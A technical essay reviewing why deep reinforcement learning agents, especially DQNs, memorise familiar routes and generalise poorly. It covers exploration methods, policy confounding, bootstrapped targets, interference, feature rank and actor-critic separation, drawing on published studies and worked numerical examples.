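Suppose a maze is a single L-shaped corridor with 11 positions. The corridor runs right from position 1 to position 6, then upwards to position 11. The agent starts in position 1, and every other position holds a pellet worth one point. A trained agent walks to the end without turning back, so it makes one move from each of positions 1 to 10.

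The *position rule* is to go right in positions 1 to 5 and up in positions 6 to 10. The *pellet rule* is to move towards the nearest pellet. On the usual route, the agent has already eaten every pellet behind it and the next one is directly ahead, so the two rules always give the same move.

The same problem arises for a Q-network, which outputs values instead of moves. One network could store the values for each position, while another could compute the same values from the pellets that remain. If both networks give the same value to every action in these ten states, their bootstrapped targets and DQN loss are also identical on every recorded step. Testing them on held-out steps from the same route would not distinguish them either.

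The position rule and the pellet rule do lead to different actions in an episode off the familiar path. For example, the agent could start in position 8 with the pellets above it gone and the six in positions 2 to 7 still there. Under the position rule it would go up and collect nothing, while under the pellet rule it would go back down the corridor and collect all six.

This is the reasoning behind Annasamy and Sycara's remark that training gives a network no incentive to learn relations between objects. But the pellet rule fits the data as well as the position rule does, so we can't predict from their equal losses which one a network will learn. We also need to know something about the network, the training method or the data.

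The network's design could favour either rule, since convolutional filters help with the pellet rule and fully connected layers can easily fit separate positions. If one rule needs smaller weights, regularisation favours it, but which rule that is also depends on the design. More varied data has a more predictable effect because it changes the loss itself. If some training episodes start in position 8 with pellets only below, the buffer will contain that position with two different best moves, and no rule based on position alone can fit both. (Exploring from the usual start could not produce this state, because the agent has to eat the lower pellets to reach position 8.) A network could still memorise each position together with its pattern of pellets, but ten pellets can form up to 1,024 patterns, so the number of cases to memorise grows quickly while the pellet rule stays the same.

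Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu give a similar example in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In the Procgen game Bigfish, the player is a fish that eats smaller fish and dies if it touches a bigger one. In their simplified training level, the agent can quickly earn a point by moving up, and the rule "move up" fits its experience as well as "avoid the big fish" does. In the test level, moving up leads into a big fish. An agent that had also explored a slower route in training, down and to the right, would have reached one of the states in the test level and learned how to escape from it.

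### Better play, narrower data

An agent's data can become narrower as it improves. Early in training nearly every action is random, so the agent explores widely, but later it mostly follows its best route. On a route of ten moves, an agent with an ε of 0.1 has a 35% chance of taking no random action, and with an ε of 0.01 the chance is 90%. A replay buffer of limited size discards its oldest steps first, so it eventually loses the data from early exploration. The network then trains almost entirely on the usual route, and its errors elsewhere persist because the agent no longer goes there.

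*Bad Habits* (2023) introduces the term *policy confounding* for false correlations that a policy creates by influencing what the agent observes. In the L-shaped maze, the agent at position 8 always finds a pellet directly above it, but only because it never turns back. If it stepped up to position 9 and came back down, that pellet would be gone.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes failures on alternative trajectories in the same environment from failures after the environment's rewards, appearance or rules change. It cites Lan and colleagues' relay experiments as part of the evidence for policy confounding, but the robots in those experiments may have fallen only because they lacked practice.

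An Atari agent that improves may reach later levels and encounter more kinds of state than before, so better play doesn't always narrow the data. The loop in which an agent's play narrows the data it learns from is most plausible once progress has stalled and the agent keeps repeating a route it has already mastered.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with a DQN in a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. The agent earned one point for reaching a goal square. It trained from 40 starting states, and its replay buffer held all 500,000 steps of training. In different runs, ε fell from 1 to 0.01 over periods ranging from the first 50,000 steps to the whole run.

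The length of this period had little effect on the training return, but longer exploration gave the agent an optimal policy in a larger share of the *reachable states*, those that some policy could reach from the training starts. It also improved the return from 40 new reachable starts and from 40 that were unreachable because their doorways were in new places. These results are averages over 100 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

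A longer run of a million steps gives the best evidence for the narrowing loop. Exploration ended halfway through, and the return from new starts then began to fall. The buffer kept all its data, but the usual routes made up a growing share of it and therefore of the random draws. When Weltevrede and colleagues instead drew every distinct state-action pair equally often, the decline disappeared and the agent kept improving on new starts, although its training performance was worse than with ordinary draws.

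They also tested the features by freezing the convolutional layers and the first fully connected layer, then training a new output layer on a narrow set of steps from the usual routes. This recovered the agent's original return both in training and from new starts. The return from new starts was higher when the frozen layers came from an agent with more diverse data. Freezing only the convolutional layers worked much less well. The diverse data had apparently improved the features in the first fully connected layer, which Witty and colleagues could not assess because they retrained that layer in their Amidar test.

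However, the grid is tiny compared with an Atari game, and its image is always centred on the agent, so the network can't use the agent's place on the screen as a cue. The experiment therefore shows that narrow data produce less general features, but not that they produce the position rule.

### Exploring where the estimates disagree

A lack of data can cause failures even without a neural network. Jiang and colleagues trained tabular Q-learning agents on a 5 × 5 grid, always starting from one corner, with the goal at the far end of the same edge. They then tested the agents from a different corner. All the agents learned the training route, but those that explored with random actions often failed from the new corner, even with an ε of 0.9.

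Agents that used an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) reliably found the best route from both corners. Instead of exploring at random, they chose the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has tried the action in that state, and c sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 steps with c = 1, the bonus is 0.26 for an action the agent has tried 100 times and 2.63 for one it has tried once. The bonus keeps sending the agent to neglected parts of the grid after it has mastered its route. A table has no features to overfit, so the failures from the new corner came from entries the agent had rarely updated.

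Jiang and colleagues suspected that poor exploration was also why Q-learning methods lagged behind policy-gradient methods on Procgen, and they tested some rival explanations. When agents trained on a single level, DQN learned about as fast as PPO, so it was not generally a slower learner. Telling the Q-network which level it was playing did not improve its training performance. A third explanation had more support. The same screen can lead to different returns in different levels, and a network that must give one number for each action can be accurate only by picking up on details that identify the level. QR-DQN, which predicts a distribution of returns, is less affected by this and did better than DQN, but better exploration brought a larger gain.

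Their method, *Exploration via Distributional Ensemble* (EDE), adds exploration to QR-DQN. A table can count visits, but a network rarely sees exactly the same screen twice, so EDE uses disagreement between several estimates instead. Five output *heads* share the same convolutional layers, and each predicts 200 quantiles of the return, numbers that together describe its distribution. The relevant disagreement is

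$$\sigma_{\text{epi}}^2(s,a)=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{ij}(s,a)-\bar\theta_j(s,a)\right)^2$$

where θ with subscripts i and j is head i's estimate of quantile j, the bar marks the average over heads, M is the number of heads and N is the number of quantiles.

Suppose an ensemble has two heads and two quantiles. One head predicts returns of 0 and 10, and the other predicts 2 and 12. Each estimate is 1 away from the average for its quantile, so the disagreement is 1. The averages, 1 and 11, have a variance of 25. The disagreement is *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data should shrink. The variance of 25 is *aleatoric* uncertainty, which might remain however much data the agent collects, for example because the same screen leads to 1 point in some levels and 11 in others. EDE leaves aleatoric uncertainty out and picks the action with the highest Q + φσ_epi. It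 also gives each of 64 parallel copies of the game its own multiplier φ, from about 18 down to about 0.5, so that some copies keep exploring late in training.

Adding the disagreement bonus improved QR-DQN more than adding the varied multipliers did, and adding both worked best. Exploring towards both kinds of uncertainty did much worse, and a plain DQN with that sort of bonus scored below a DQN without it. EDE's median score on held-out levels was nearly three times that of QR-DQN, though its five heads made training about 2.4 times slower.

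The table compares EDE with PPO in five games. Jiang and colleagues adapted the tables of rival scores from an earlier study.

| Game | PPO, training | PPO, held-out | EDE, training | EDE, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Ninja | 7.3 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 6.1 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

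EDE's big successes on held-out levels, in Bigfish and Dodgeball, came with training scores about three times as high as PPO's. Its two failures, in Miner and Heist, have different causes. In Miner, EDE barely learned the training levels. Its score of 1.1 on them is slightly below the 1.24 that Keshari later measured for random play. In Heist, EDE did as well as PPO on the training levels but worse on new ones, so it had a generalisation problem that exploration did not fix.

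These scores can't show what exploration contributes when training returns are equal, because EDE is meant to improve training too. The tables also leave out QR-DQN, the more natural comparison. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that better exploration may help on new levels partly by raising training performance. In many Procgen games, methods with higher training scores also scored higher on held-out levels.

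### When wider coverage fails

Exploring more states within the training levels can plausibly help an agent in states that no policy could reach from those levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cross-shaped grid, where the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to move to the centre. Each of the four training levels has its own starting arm and background colour, so on the direct routes the colour alone predicts the right move. PPO agents learned all four levels perfectly but failed with a new background colour. If an agent visits every arm in every level, each colour occurs with all four moves, so colour no longer predicts the right one. PPO agents trained this way could cope with the new colour.

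Extra data can also make an agent's action values less accurate. In a larger version of the four-room task, Weltevrede and colleagues added a small share of random steps to a DQN's replay buffer. The training return hardly changed and the return on unreachable test levels rose slightly, but the average error in the action values increased.

The error comes from bootstrapped targets. Suppose a random move takes the agent into a corner where its best action has a true value of 0.5. If the agent has never tried that action, the network can only estimate its value, and an estimate of 0.9 gives the random move a target of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89 when the correct target is 0.50. During random exploration, the agent often moves on without trying the best action, so the estimate isn't corrected. The additional step breaks one false correlation, but the network may have to learn a new one to fit the wrong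 target.

Their remedy, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with an exploration phase of random length, from which the agent learns nothing. The agent then treats the state it has reached as the start of an ordinary episode, so it practises its own best policy from there and can correct its estimates. Witty and colleagues similarly varied where practice begins by using random starts in Amidar, and Lan and colleagues did so by restarting from old states. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, used PPO, and the later study extended the method to DQN and other algorithms.

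In the four-room task, Explore-Go improved the DQN's return on unreachable levels and lowered its value error, even when the exploration steps counted toward the training budget. With PPO, it lowered the training return but raised the test return, so better training performance can't explain the gain.

More exploration alone did not achieve this. A DQN with EDE's varied multipliers tried more of the possible state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agent but did worse on new levels. A DQN with an exploration bonus 50 times larger than usual also did worse than the Explore-Go agent on new levels, although its buffer was more diverse than the ordinary DQN's. Both DQNs had larger value errors than the Explore-Go agent. Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that generalisation seems to depend on accurate values as well as wide coverage, but they acknowledge that they have not fully isolated the trade-off.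 Explore-Go changes coverage and value accuracy together, and nearly all their tasks involve reaching a place, which is easy to practise from many starts.

Exploration also cannot remove a false cue that holds almost everywhere in the training game. In ordinary Pong, for example, the position of the opponent's paddle would still predict the ball's position well if the agent explored more.

### An agent that cannot know which level it is in

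Even if an agent's data covers the training levels completely, some uncertainty about new levels remains. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that, because of this uncertainty, a deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state) can be a poor choice at test time.

Suppose each level shows two doors and a map that indicates which one is the exit. The agent has 20 tries. If it opens the wrong door, it loses one point and the screen stays the same. It has learned to read every training map correctly, so its best policy in training is to open the door it reads from the map, which gives a return of 0. On new maps, it is right 80% of the time. The table gives the expected return on those maps.

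| Policy on a new level | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always open the more likely door | −4.0 |
| Choose a door at random each time | −1.0 |
| Open the more likely door with probability 2/3 each time | −0.8 |
| Try the more likely door, then switch if it is wrong | −0.2 |

The first policy makes no mistakes on 80% of levels, but on the other 20% it opens the wrong door 20 times. A policy that chooses at random makes one mistake on average before it finds the exit. The last policy is the best, but it requires a memory of the failed attempt, which a network whose only input is the unchanged screen does not have.

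The probability of 2/3 comes from a general rule for policies without memory. If door a is right with probability p_a and the agent opens it with probability π_a, the expected number of mistakes (ignoring the limit on tries) is

$$\sum_a p_a\left(\frac{1}{\pi_a}-1\right)$$

which is smallest when each π_a is proportional to the square root of p_a. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1.

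Ghosh and colleagues call the problem *implicit partial observability*. The map contains everything the agent needs, but the agent's limited training leaves several games possible, each with its own link between maps and doors, and the agent can't see which one it is playing. They formalise this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable decision problem in which each episode begins with a draw the agent can't see from the games consistent with the training data.

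Adding randomness is not a general solution. If the agent reads 99% of new maps correctly, always opening the more likely door loses only 0.2 points on average, while choosing at random still loses 1. The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is in each state, which may partly explain why Keshari's PPO agents did better with sampled actions in Miner and Heist but with greedy ones in Fruitbot.

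Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a DQN that had to name the item of clothing in a picture. A wrong guess lost the agent one point, and it then guessed again, up to 20 times. Before training, they filled the replay buffer with every possible guess for all 10,000 training pictures, so poor exploration could not explain any failure. On new pictures, the DQN either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit. Two variants with the same training performance did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other tried the remaining labels in order of likelihood.

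The result offers another explanation for the endless loops of Charniak's Q-learning agent. A greedy agent may repeat a useless action because it wrongly rates that action best and cannot detect that it has failed, rather than because it is replaying a memorised route. This explanation applies less to games where a mistake changes the screen, since the network then receives a new input and may choose a different action.

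Ghosh and colleagues also built a method, LEEP, to reduce the problem. It uses PPO rather than Q-learning. LEEP trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalises each policy for differing from their combination, and keeps any action to which at least one of them gives a high probability. On held-out Procgen levels, it beat ordinary PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in Bigfish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's held-out return fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, while LEEP avoided this decline.

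## Do Q-learning's targets make generalisation worse?

When several rules fit an agent's data equally well, how the network learns may affect which one it adopts. A DQN learns from bootstrapped targets, which depend on its own estimates, and several experiments suggest that such targets lead a network to treat each state separately, much as a table does. Most of this evidence comes from measurements on training states rather than from play on held-out levels. Another possible cause of poor generalisation is that predicting returns, with any kind of target, requires details of a level that choosing an action does not.

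### Two states that share weights

Suppose an agent moves back and forth between two states, A and B, and earns one point per move. With a discount of 0.99, each state has a true value of 100. The network's current estimates are 88 for A and 92 for B, so both should go up.

A *Monte Carlo* target is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent actually goes on to collect, which is 100 for both states. The one-step bootstrapped target is 1 + 0.99 × 92 = 92.08 for A and 1 + 0.99 × 88 = 88.12 for B. B's target is lower than its current estimate, so the first correction moves B's estimate the wrong way. (In a table, repeated corrections would still bring both estimates to 100 eventually.)

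In a network, correcting A's estimate also changes B's. *Gradient interference* measures how an update for one state affects the loss at the other:

$$\rho_{A,B}=\nabla_\theta J(A)\cdot\nabla_\theta J(B)$$

J is the loss at a state, and its gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Bengio (2022), in *Generalization, optimization, diverse generation*, derives ρ, the interference between states A and B, from a single step of gradient descent. After an update for B with step size α, the loss at A changes by about −αρ. Positive interference therefore means that learning about one state lowers the loss at the other, and negative interference means that it raises it.

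If J is half the squared error and the target is held fixed during the update, the interference is

$$\rho_{A,B}=\delta_A\,\delta_B\,\nabla_\theta V(A)\cdot\nabla_\theta V(B)$$

where V is the estimated value of a state and δ is the estimate minus the target. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call the product of the two value gradients *function interference*. It measures how strongly the two estimates move together, whatever their targets are.

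Suppose the function interference between A and B is 0.8 and each gradient has a length of 1. With Monte Carlo targets, the errors are −12 and −8, so ρ is 76.8 and an update for either state also reduces the other's error. With bootstrapped targets, the errors are −4.08 and 3.88, so ρ is −12.7. With a step size of 0.1 and one update for each state, Monte Carlo targets raise A's estimate by 1.84 and B's by 1.76. With bootstrapped targets, the two updates almost cancel, and A's estimate rises by 0.10 while B's falls by 0.06.

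The network could fit the bootstrapped targets faster by using separate weights for A and B, but what it learned about one state would then not affect the other. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network needs some interference to extrapolate at all, although a lot of interference may make it extrapolate wrongly.

Low interference can still improve the training score. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, found that training scores can stop improving because learning a later part of a game damages the policy that gets the agent there. A network that represents states separately avoids this damage, so the same separation that makes generalisation worse may raise the training score.

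### Fixed and moving targets

Bengio, Pineau and Precup turned image classification into a game to compare Q-learning with supervised learning on similar data. The agent starts with an 8 × 8 window onto a photograph of a house number or an everyday object. On each step it can move the window, which reveals more of the image, or guess the label. The game ends after a correct guess or 20 steps. Some agents learned with Double DQN and others with REINFORCE, which needs no value estimates. Ordinary classifiers with the same architectures learned from labelled images. The researchers then tested all of them on new images.

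Given enough training images, Double DQN agents with lower function interference tended to have larger generalisation gaps, whereas classifiers with lower interference tended to have smaller ones. The Double DQN result fits the idea that low interference is a sign of memorisation. But when Bengio and colleagues combined the results for all training set sizes, the correlation for value-based agents was too weak to show a clear trend, and the number of training images explained nearly all the variation in the gap. Networks trained on ordinary regression problems, which have no bootstrapping, behaved much like the value-based agents, so some of the contrast with classifiers may come from predicting a number instead of a class.

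Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on recorded play by a strong agent in Ms Pacman, Asterix and Seaquest. After an update on one step, they measured how the bootstrapped loss changed on the 30 steps before and after it. Three groups of networks had fixed targets: the actual returns, the strong agent's own action values, or one-step targets calculated from those values. In all three, the loss also fell on neighbouring steps, especially within about ten steps of the update. With ordinary Q-learning, the improvement on neighbouring steps was less than a tenth as large, and with some optimisers the loss there rose slightly.

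The one-step targets based on the strong agent's values gave almost the same results as the values themselves. Looking only one step ahead is therefore harmless if the next state's value is accurate and fixed. The problem in ordinary Q-learning seems to be that this value comes from a network that is still inaccurate and changing. This is consistent with the "TD-overfitting" reported in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*.

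A *multi-step target* relies less on the network's estimates, because it adds up n actual rewards before using one:

$$G^{(n)}=r_1+\gamma r_2+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}r_n+\gamma^n V(s_n)$$

TD(λ) averages these targets over all n, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. At λ = 0 only the one-step target counts, and as λ approaches 1 the average approaches the Monte Carlo target. In the two-state example, λ = 0.99 gives both A and B a target of about 95, so both corrections are in the right direction.

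In recorded games of Ms Pacman, raising λ made the gradients of neighbouring states more alike. Bengio and colleagues take this as a sign that TD(λ) improves generalisation. However, those neighbours all lie on the same recorded trajectories, and a network could share what it learns along a familiar trajectory but still fail in states outside it. To find out whether multi-step targets help in unfamiliar states, an experimenter would have to train DQNs with different values of n on the same levels and compare their scores on new ones.

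### Which errors disappear first?

The two-state example also helps explain the analysis in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022). The errors of −12 and −8 consist of a shared error of −10 and a difference of 2 either way. Under one-step targets, the shared error shrinks very slowly because A and B each take their target from the other's low estimate, while the difference between them is visible immediately and disappears quickly.

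Lyle and colleagues prove a general version of this for a table of values under a fixed policy. They split the error into components, each with a number λᵢ that describes how it varies from one state to the next. (This λ is unrelated to the one in TD(λ).) A component that is the same in every state has λᵢ = 1, and one that flips sign at every step has λᵢ = −1. After training time t, the remaining error in each component is

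$$e_i(t)=e^{-(1-\gamma\lambda_i)t}\,e_i(0)$$

At γ = 0.99, the constant component of the error shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and the alternating component at 1.99, about 200 times as fast. With Monte Carlo targets, all components shrink at the same rate.

Supervised networks tend to learn broad patterns first and fit individual examples later. Lyle and colleagues argue that bootstrapping instead makes a Q-network fit abrupt differences between states while its features are forming, and that the network then keeps features that separate states rather than connect them.

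They tested this by measuring how widely updates spread. After an update on one recorded step, they noted the change in the network's value for every state in a sample, and repeated this for each step to fill a matrix:

$$A_{i,j}=V_{\theta_i}(x_j)-V_\theta(x_j)$$

where θ with subscript i stands for the weights after the update on step i. In a table, each update changes only one entry, so the matrix has non-zero numbers only on its diagonal and its rank is as high as possible. If the whole network had a single weight, every update would change the values in the same pattern and the rank would be 1. Lyle and colleagues call an approximate version of this number the *update rank*. A high update rank suggests memorisation.

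In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank rose well above its starting level within about five million frames, but it stayed low in agents trained without reward. Some rise is unavoidable, because an untrained network responds similarly to every screen and any network that learns to play must start telling screens apart, so comparing Q-learning with another learning rule would be more informative.

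Lyle and colleagues made such a comparison on Procgen, using PPO and DAAC, a policy-gradient method with separate actor and critic networks. Early in training, DAAC's critic had the highest update rank and the actors had the lowest. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to bootstrapping, but the critic also had a different task from the actor. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021), which introduced DAAC, defines the critic's target as the discounted reward over the rest of the episode, which involves no bootstrapping. If Lyle and colleagues used the same target, the critic's high update rank must come from predicting values, with little contribution from bootstrapping.

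### Copying a trained agent into a fresh network

If moving targets early in training do lasting damage to the features, a new network never trained on such targets should generalise better. *Distillation* trains a new network, the student, to copy the outputs of a trained one, the teacher, on recorded states. The teacher's outputs stay fixed.

Lyle and colleagues first distilled Q-networks trained on four Atari games into student networks. Some students learned to reproduce the teacher's value for every action, and others learned only which action it chose. The researchers tested whether each network kept to the same action when they added noise to the screen or blended two screens together. Both kinds of student were more consistent than their teachers. Those that copied actions were the most consistent and matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

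Noise and blended screens are poor substitutes for a new layout. A blend of two screens never occurs in the game, and neither does Annasamy and Sycara's screen with several Pacmans. A student could ignore noise and still fail to collect an extra pellet.

A second experiment did use held-out levels, but its teachers were PPO agents, each trained on ten Procgen levels. The students learned to reproduce their teachers' action probabilities on recorded states from those levels. Their generalisation gaps were similar to the teachers' or smaller, and they scored clearly higher than the teachers on held-out levels in Bigfish, Caveflyer, Chaser, Climber and Bossfight. The students saw no additional levels, so a shortage of levels can't fully explain the teachers' lower scores.

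Lyle and colleagues credit both the fixed targets and the absence of bootstrapped value learning. The experiment changed these together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show whether a distilled Q-network would perform better on new levels. Testing this would require Q-learning teachers, with one group of students copying the teachers' values and another copying only their actions.

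### Effective rank

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reported what looks like the opposite problem in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their Q-networks came to represent different states too similarly.

They collected the last hidden layer's features into a matrix Φ, with one row per state-action pair and one column per feature. The matrix's singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how strongly the features spread out in each of d independent directions. The *effective rank* is the number of directions needed to account for 99% of their total:

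$$\mathrm{srank}(\Phi)=\min\left\{k:\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i}\ge 0.99\right\}$$

If a network has four features and the singular values are 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first two make up 99.5% of the total, so the effective rank is 2.

Kumar and colleagues trained DQNs on fixed sets of recorded Atari play. The effective rank fell after an initial period of learning, often to between 20 and 100 out of a possible 512, and scores generally fell with it. Training on four times as much data did not prevent this drop in rank. In agents that collected their own data, the rank dropped sooner when they made more updates per step.

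There is good evidence that bootstrapping causes the effective rank to collapse. The rank did not collapse when the networks learned from Monte Carlo returns instead. It still collapsed when each round of training started with fresh weights, so lasting damage from early training cannot be the only cause. In a small grid world where the true action values were known, the features also became steadily worse at expressing those values, even with the best possible output weights.

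These results all concern performance on the training task. Kumar and colleagues note that some loss of rank usually helps generalisation in supervised learning, so a lower effective rank could come with either a larger or a smaller gap between performance on training levels and on new ones. An agent whose features have collapsed may play badly everywhere, whereas Annasamy and Sycara's Ms Pacman agent was puzzling because it played well and still ignored a new pellet.

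The findings on update rank and effective rank are compatible because update rank describes how a correction spreads from one state to others, while effective rank describes how many independent directions the features use. A network with 50 usable directions could still learn separate responses to 50 groups of screens and have no direction left that responds to an unexpected pellet. Finding out whether this happens in practice requires measuring update rank, effective rank and the score on new levels in the same Q-networks.

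### Double descent

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that a large Q-network can end up behaving like a small one. But in supervised learning, a larger network can generalise better. As the network grows, its test error may first fall, then rise around the size at which it can just fit all the training data, and then fall again. This pattern is called *double descent*, and it can also appear as training continues in a network of fixed size.

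Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary evidence for the same effect in reinforcement learning. They trained A2C agents with five network sizes on FrozenLake, a small grid game, and tracked the *entropy* of each policy:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action in a state and 1.39 if it chooses equally among four actions. In the smallest networks, entropy settled near zero within 2,000 episodes. In the largest, it stayed higher for much longer, and one network's entropy fell, rose and fell again. Veselý and colleagues interpret a sustained fall as a sign that the agent has found a more general policy.

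Entropy can't support this interpretation, since a memorised policy can have entropy as low as a general one's. The list agent in the three-ball game ignores the screen and has an entropy of zero. The study included no held-out levels or Q-learning agents, and Veselý and colleagues leave tests on Procgen to later work. For now, the study gives no reason to expect larger Q-networks to stop memorising.

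### What predicting the return requires

Raileanu and Fergus make a different argument, which would apply even if every target were accurate. They compare two levels of the Procgen game Ninja. The opening screens are equivalent except for their colours, and the best move in both is to go right. A PPO agent finishes the level with the black background in 24 steps and the one with the blue background in 50. The agent earns 10 points at the end of a level and nothing before then, so the opening screen of the shorter level has a higher value.

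With a discount of 0.99, the two values are about 7.9 and 6.1. To predict them from the opening screen, a network has to recognise the level, for example by its background. The background is useless for choosing a move and misleading in a new level with a black background. If the actor and critic share layers, the actor can also use the features that identify the level.

Raileanu and Fergus found signs of this in a PPO agent trained on 200 levels. Its value estimates rose almost linearly over the course of a Ninja level, as they would if they tracked the number of steps remaining, while those of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not. In Plunder and Maze, agents trained on more levels predicted values less accurately but scored higher on new levels. This correlation alone is weak support, because a larger training set makes values harder to fit and generalisation easier, whether or not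 fitting values accurately affects generalisation.

Their new method is a better test. In DAAC, the critic has its own network. The actor's network learns to predict only the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average:

$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

The advantage of going right should depend much less on how long the level is. A second version, IDAAC, also trains the actor's features so that another network cannot predict which of two screens came earlier in an episode. The scores below are averages over all 16 Procgen games and ten runs, scaled so that PPO scores 100. PPG, another method, separates the two jobs for part of training but still uses the value function to train the actor's network.

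| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC scored lower than PPG on the training levels and higher on new ones, so its advantage on new levels didn't come just from learning the training levels better. Raileanu and Fergus also tested two variants in four games. One used a single network that predicted both value and advantage, and the other used separate networks but had the actor predict value instead of advantage. Both did worse than DAAC on new levels, but they also did worse on the training levels, which makes these two comparisons less decisive. Garcin and colleagues' later measurements of actors' and critics' features fit the same argument.

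A Q-network has no separate actor, so it can't use DAAC's remedy. In the Ninja example, a wasted step that delays the goal by one step lowers the return by 1%, or about 0.08 points in the shorter level. The returns of the two levels differ by 1.8 points, more than 20 times as much. Most of the variation in return that the DQN loss trains the network to fit is therefore irrelevant to choosing the next move.

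The dueling architecture in Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent only partly separates value from advantage, because both estimates use the same convolutional layers and the loss depends on their sum. Raileanu and Fergus consider Q-learning a different case because it does not learn a policy directly, and they did not test Q-networks.

The argument is also less clear for a single Atari game, which has no separate levels to recognise. Incidental details can still help a network predict returns in such a game, but value prediction alone could not explain why DQN depended so heavily on the bricks in Beylier and colleagues' Breakout tests.

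### Policy-gradient agents also fail

Q-learning is not the only cause of memorised play, because many agents that learn by other methods also fail in unfamiliar states. PPO agents failed on many new levels in CoinRun and lost at Pong when the opponent froze. In the relay tests on Humanoid, they fell more often than SAC agents, which do learn a Q-function.

These failures don't fully rule out bootstrapping as a cause, because PPO and similar methods usually train a critic alongside the actor. REINFORCE is a cleaner control because it needs neither bootstrapping nor a value estimate. In Charniak's empty room, REINFORCE agents still did far worse on new boards than random movement would have, so fitting a policy to a few boards was enough to produce the failure. Q-learning did even worse, so the learning rule may have an additional effect.

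*Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*, an undated set of slides by Littman, describes a more direct comparison in CoinRun. A DQN and a PPO agent used the same network design and played at the middle of three difficulty settings. The DQN generalised to new levels, "but less well". However, it had trained for 20 million steps and the PPO agent for 50 million, so the difference may come from the amount of training. Comparing DQN and PPO agents with equal training and similar scores on the training levels would give a much better estimate of how much Q-learning itself adds to the gap.
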